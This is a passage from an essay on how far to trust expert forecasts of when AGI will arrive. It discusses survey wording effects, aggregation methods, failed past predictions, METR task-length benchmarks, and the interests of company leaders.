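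It also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the answer was 2098. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that did every task better and more cheaply could do every job. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines both questions as being about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them that way. The researchers who ran the latest survey aren't sure why the answers are 56 years apart. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of typical tasks, while "every occupation" makes them look for the hardest one. The answers can't be very precise if a change in wording moves them that much.

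The results also depend on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each person gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Combining is difficult because different methods can give different dates. If five researchers expected AGI in 2030, 2032, 2045, 2080 and 2150, the middle date would be 2045 but the average would be 2067.

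Experts' predicted dates have stayed roughly the same since the early 2010s, though. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was around 2040 to 2050, then about thirty years away. The definitions differ, but recent surveys still give dates in or near that range, which is now less than twenty-five years away.

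### Forecasts that came too early

The founders of AI were often far too optimistic. Mitchell collected some of their forecasts, along with more recent ones, for a talk in January 2022. Those with clear deadlines are easiest to check:

| Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Shannon, 1961: a laboratory will produce something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971 to 1976 | Wrong |
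| Herbert Simon, 1965: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| Shane Legg, 2008: AI will pass human level | Mid-2020s | Depends on the definition |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2015: Facebook aims to beat people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition | 2020 to 2025 | Mixed |
| Elon Musk, 2019: Tesla will have more than a million fully self-driving cars | 2020 | Wrong |

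Simon had helped to write Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. If its success convinced him, his forecast is a good example of the first-step fallacy. The program could not learn to drive a lorry or calm a patient, and twenty years of faster computers would not have changed that.

Legg's forecast is harder to judge. By the Forecasting Research Institute's definition it has failed or is about to, but about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey would say he was right. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. That is a much easier standard than beating nine out of ten professionals in every office job.

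Mitchell chose her examples to show that AI is harder than people expect, so they aren't a fair sample of forecasts. A list of experts who were too pessimistic about AI progress would look just as convincing. In her talk, she also quoted the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who in 2019 expected superintelligence to take about eighty years and thought most of his colleagues expected it sooner.

### Forecasts of limits that models passed

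Such a list would include Bar-Hillel on the word "pen" and Dreyfus on chess. Yann LeCun made a more recent forecast in a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn that pushing a table also moves whatever is on it, because he believed that no text explains this. Within little more than a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun may be right that text is a poor way to learn physical skills, since the models can still fail to handle a real object on a real table, but he was wrong that they could not learn this particular fact from text.

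Surveys have also underestimated the speed of progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, finds the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a task takes a skilled person. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened a survey asking its panel to predict this figure, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

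So the model covered about 84% of the expected rise with more than seven months to go. The median expert also expected models to take until 2030 to manage eight-hour tasks this reliably, although eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond Mythos's result. That forecast now looks slow, but software tasks suit current training methods particularly well because a program can check the answers. Fast progress on them is only limited evidence about jobs that have no exactly defined right answer.

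The AI Impacts surveys show a similar pattern over a longer period. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. AI Impacts found that in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for human-level performance moved one to five decades earlier, depending on the question.

If forecasters have taken everything they know into account, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their dates next. Three revisions toward earlier dates are weak evidence that researchers had been reacting too slowly to progress, because all three would go that way one time in eight even if each were equally likely to go either way. Forecasters can also overreact, so it would be a mistake to assume that the dates will keep moving earlier.

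### Changes since October 2026

The newest forecasts are mostly bolder. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, moved its dates later during 2025. In November 2026 it predicted, in the title of an update listed among the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), that the "Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI far faster than people could by themselves. The forecast concerns AI speeding up AI research and does not specify whether the resulting systems would still be language models.

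The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions on 8 October with "AGI 2027". Benaich scores his own predictions every year, and of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score the new prediction, points out that the report doesn't define AGI. Without a definition, supporters could declare the prediction right next year by pointing to whichever system looked best, and critics could reject it by pointing to anything that system still couldn't do.

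### How far to trust the experts

People who build the largest models know things that outsiders don't, including how unreleased systems perform. They also profit when others believe that general intelligence is close. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded company leaders' claims that it is close as marketing spin that helps justify hundreds of billions of dollars in spending. One of its examples was a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AGI could come as early as 2026. He said only what could happen, so his claim can't really turn out wrong, which is another reason to give it little weight.

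Academic researchers have interests too. Someone who has spent a career on symbolic methods or robots has a reason to hope that language models won't be enough, although this doesn't make them wrong. Academics are also further from the newest systems. In the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what company leaders were warning about. The figures alone can't show how much of that gap comes from the leaders' interests and how much from what they know.

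The AI Impacts survey mostly reached people outside the leading companies. Its organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and 10% replied, leaving 1,580 people in the analysis. The organisers think researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less in such venues. The people who answered in December 2024 had not seen GPT-5 or Astra, and neither had AAAI's respondents.

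Experts' reasons for their forecasts are more useful than the dates they predict, because other people can check the reasons. AAAI's panel said in 2025 that current systems struggled to plan far ahead, couldn't learn continuously and lacked human-like memory for events. Ten months later, Hassabis listed much the same gaps and added learning from just a few examples. Their agreement is more persuasive than either claim alone, because the panel was made up largely of academics, while Hassabis runs a laboratory that would benefit if people believed it was close to general intelligence. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories also fits their account.
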